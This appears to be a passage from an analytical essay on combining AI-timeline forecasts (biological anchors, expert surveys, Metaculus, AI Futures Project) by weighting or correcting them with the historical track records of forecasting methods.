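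Another reason to distrust the ranking is that the high score for quantitative trends depends heavily on NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had the best record of any document with more than seven forecasts. The analysts rated how much interpretation they needed to check each forecast. For *Outlook for Space*, 79% of the forecasts needed a moderate amount, the largest share in the study, and none could be checked without interpretation. The analysts therefore had more room to be generous with this document than with any other, though this doesn't mean that they were.

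### What sort of forecast is biological anchors?

A current forecast can be hard to match to an old category because it may fit several. Biological anchors is an explicit model, so the calculation above used the record of models. But it relies on three extrapolated trends (chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms), so it could just as well be called quantitative trend analysis, which would make its weight 0.74. Ajeya Cotra also chose the weights on the six anchors by judgment, which resembles expert sourcing. If it were classed that way, both forecasts would have the same record and the pool would return to 43.5%.

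Mullins has a category called "multiple" for forecasts that combine methods, with a success rate of 100%. Using this category would give biological anchors a weight of 0.86, based entirely on seven forecasts in one 1983 report on agriculture.

One could also score the model's parts separately. To get the date right, the model needs both a correct trend in affordable computation and a correct threshold. If the first has the 48% record of quantitative trends, the second has the 16% record of expert judgment, and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is about 8%. The weight on biological anchors falls to 0.32 and the pooled forecast to 42%. But this method lowers the model's weight because its assumptions are explicit. The researchers in the survey presumably also had some trend and threshold in mind, yet the 16% success rate used for them is not reduced in the same way.

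A better rule is to classify a forecast by the part that contributes most of its uncertainty. For biological anchors, that is the threshold. Epoch AI reports estimates ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵² FLOP, the high end of the evolution anchor. At Cotra's projected growth of 2.5-fold a year, affordable computation would take 70 years to cross that range. Under this rule, biological anchors is closer to structured expert judgment than to trend extrapolation, although most people would classify it as a model. Whichever rule forecasters prefer, they should write down the category before they calculate the pool, so that they can't pick the category that gives the answer they like.

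The argument makes no practical difference to a pool of these two forecasts, but for the semi-informative priors, the choice between "no record" and "model" changes the pool by 14 points.

### The same calculation with forecasts from 2026

The inputs so far are old, and the two that Mullins can score happen to agree. Current forecasts disagree far more.

For expert elicitation, the closest match is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of a standing panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 (the superforecasters' is 2047), with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.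 These figures are approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

Two other current forecasts predict much earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues, who combine a model with several trend extrapolations and their own judgment, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The Metaculus forecast from February 2026 had a median of 2033 for AGI. Davidson's semi-informative priors can again supply a base rate, though they date from 2021.

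To pool them, all four need a probability for the same date. The year 2033 is convenient because Metaculus gives it directly:

| Forecast | Event | By 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 80% (assumed) |
| Metaculus, February | AGI, with human-level abilities in all areas | 50% |
| Expert panel, April and May | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 7% |
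| Semi-informative priors, 2021 | Transformative AI | 3% |

The 7% comes from a gamma curve that starts in 2026 and matches the panel's three conditional dates to within a year. The 3% comes from interpolating between the forecast's published probabilities and removing the years that have already passed without an arrival. The 80% is the least well-supported number in the table. The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its range ends in 2027. Most of the remaining probability should fall in the next few years, but some must be left for a slowdown and modelling errors. TheZvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

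The events do not match well either. The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could have such a system internally for some time before selling it, and most of the panel would then have to agree that it qualifies. If these steps take three years, the panel's probability for the capability itself is closer to 12% than 7%. "Human-level abilities in all areas" is broader than white-collar work, and transformative AI is defined by its effects. Restating the events would narrow the 73-point gap between the first and third rows, but it can't plausibly close it.

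Leaving out the base rate for now, and counting Metaculus as expert sourcing for want of anything better, Mullins's success rates give:

| Weights | AI Futures | Metaculus | Panel | Pool for 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 46% |
| AI Futures as a model, shrunk halfway to equality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 51% |
| AI Futures as a model | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 56% |
| AI Futures as a quantitative trend | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 59% |

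With these inputs, the same success rates move the pool by 10 to 13 points, compared with a point and a half for the earlier pair. This is awkward because the documents gave no good reason to prefer one method to another. The more the current forecasts disagree, the more noise in the track record affects the pool. Adding the base-rate forecast to the third row with a weight of 0.20 lowers the pool from 56% to 45%, and a weight of 0.50 lowers it to 30%.

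The assumed 80% is as important as the weights. In the third row, raising it by ten points adds about five to the pool.

The inputs also change at very different speeds. AI Futures Project reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Over nine months, the expert panel's average rating of the impact it expects from AI by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity. The panel also answered months before METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, so part of the apparent conflict between methods is a difference in dates. Pooling a November forecast with one from May gives some weight to evidence six months out of date.

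### Do records from other technologies apply to AI?

All of these weights assume that a method's success with space technology, farming and population tells us something about its success with AI.

There is a reasonable case that it does. AI depends on computing, which has some of the longest and steadiest trends of any technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Moore's law and chess ratings as reasons for optimism about forecasting AI, and they note that the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law in its official roadmap. A trend is more likely to continue when companies plan around it. Cotra's one badly wrong projection, for algorithmic progress, had no comparably long series behind it.

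Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. They conclude that AI is harder to model than other technologies because it has many separate applications that keep changing, people have trouble defining intelligence even in humans, and there was no measure of progress towards general machine intelligence. Solar forecasters have a clear measure in dollars per watt, whereas AI forecasters have a good data series for computation but 28 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how much is needed.

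AI may also accelerate its own development, which no formula with a fixed rate of progress would predict. If a milestone was ten years away at the historical pace, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculate would cut the wait to just under six years. A speed-up that grew over time would shorten it further.

Other technologies have feedback loops too. Under Wright's law, production lowers costs, which raises demand and leads to more production. Engineers have also used computers to design better computers for decades. Yet costs in these fields mostly fell at a roughly steady exponential rate, so a feedback loop alone is a poor reason to throw out the old record. A measured acceleration is a much better reason, and METR's estimate is evidence of one, despite its wide range.

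The type of question can matter as much as the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI systems that match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of about a year earlier on conditional questions (if X happens, how likely is Y?), they did significantly worse. Nobody yet knows how well current systems do on such questions. "When will AI automate white-collar work if nobody slows it down?" is a conditional question, so a system with an excellent record on ordinary questions might still forecast it poorly.

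Longer horizons raise the same problem. Muehlhauser reports that superforecasters in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project were about as likely to be on the right side of 50% roughly 375 days before a question closed as they were at 125 days. Ordinary forecasters were close to chance at 375 days. He thinks the figures are at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly beyond a year, but 2050 is much more than a year away.

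The old record seems to apply to only some parts of an AI forecast. It supports extrapolating chip prices over ten years, with wide error bars. It is almost no help in estimating the threshold or how far AI will speed up its own development, which are the parts current forecasters disagree about most. A weight assigned to a whole method combines the parts the record applies to with the parts it doesn't.

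### Changing the forecasts instead of the weights

Another use of a track record is to correct each forecast before pooling. The correction uses the size and direction of past errors, which proportional weights leave out.

The mildest correction is to widen the forecast ranges. When Farmer and Lafond tested their simplest cost formula, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so the ranges should have been about 1.4 times as wide. Widening the expert panel's middle range by that factor, on a logarithmic scale of waiting times, changes it from 2039–2065 to 2036–2073. This favours neither side of the debate, because it adds probability to both early and late dates.

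Correcting for bias does favour one side of a disagreement. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

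The expert panel's recent answers fit this pattern. When the survey opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, by METR's measure, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. One strong AI model is a weak basis for halving all the panel's waiting times for AGI, and faster progress on software tasks need not bring AGI forward in proportion. If the waiting times were halved anyway, the panel's probability for 2033 would rise from 7% to about 21%, and the pool with AI Futures counted as a model would rise by three points.

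The errors Mullins found can be used to correct the older forecasts in the same way. Among predictions that came true, events arrived on average 6.3 years earlier than experts predicted and 1.4 years earlier than models predicted. Subtracting these errors moves the survey's median from 2059 to 2053 and that of biological anchors from 2052 to 2051. This narrows the gap between the two forecasts from seven years to two.

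This correction is wrong, because it leaves out the predicted events that had not happened when the analysts checked. Suppose one includes them, treating each median as a flat prediction of that year:

| | Biological anchors | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median, corrected for average error | 2051 | 2053 |
| Standard deviation of the timing error | 7 years | 11 years |
| Chance of arrival by 2050, if it arrives | 46% | 40% |
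| Share of predicted events that happened | 59% | 33% |
| Corrected chance by 2050 | 27% | 13% |

With weights of 0.70 and 0.30, using the track record to correct the level of the forecasts lowers the pooled forecast from the original 45% to 23%. Using the record only to set the weights had barely changed it.

That is probably too harsh. Biological anchors already gives a 22% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never, and the survey gives 26%, so the calculation partly discounts the same uncertainty twice. The old documents made flat claims that something would happen, and some of their failures were about things like universal vaccines and the share of women in the labour force. Their errors also run in the opposite direction from the recent record in AI, where most forecasts were too slow. Correcting with Mullins's data gives 23%, while correcting with the last few years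 of AI gives well above 45%. The choice of record matters far more than whether the weight on a model is 0.70 or 0.50.
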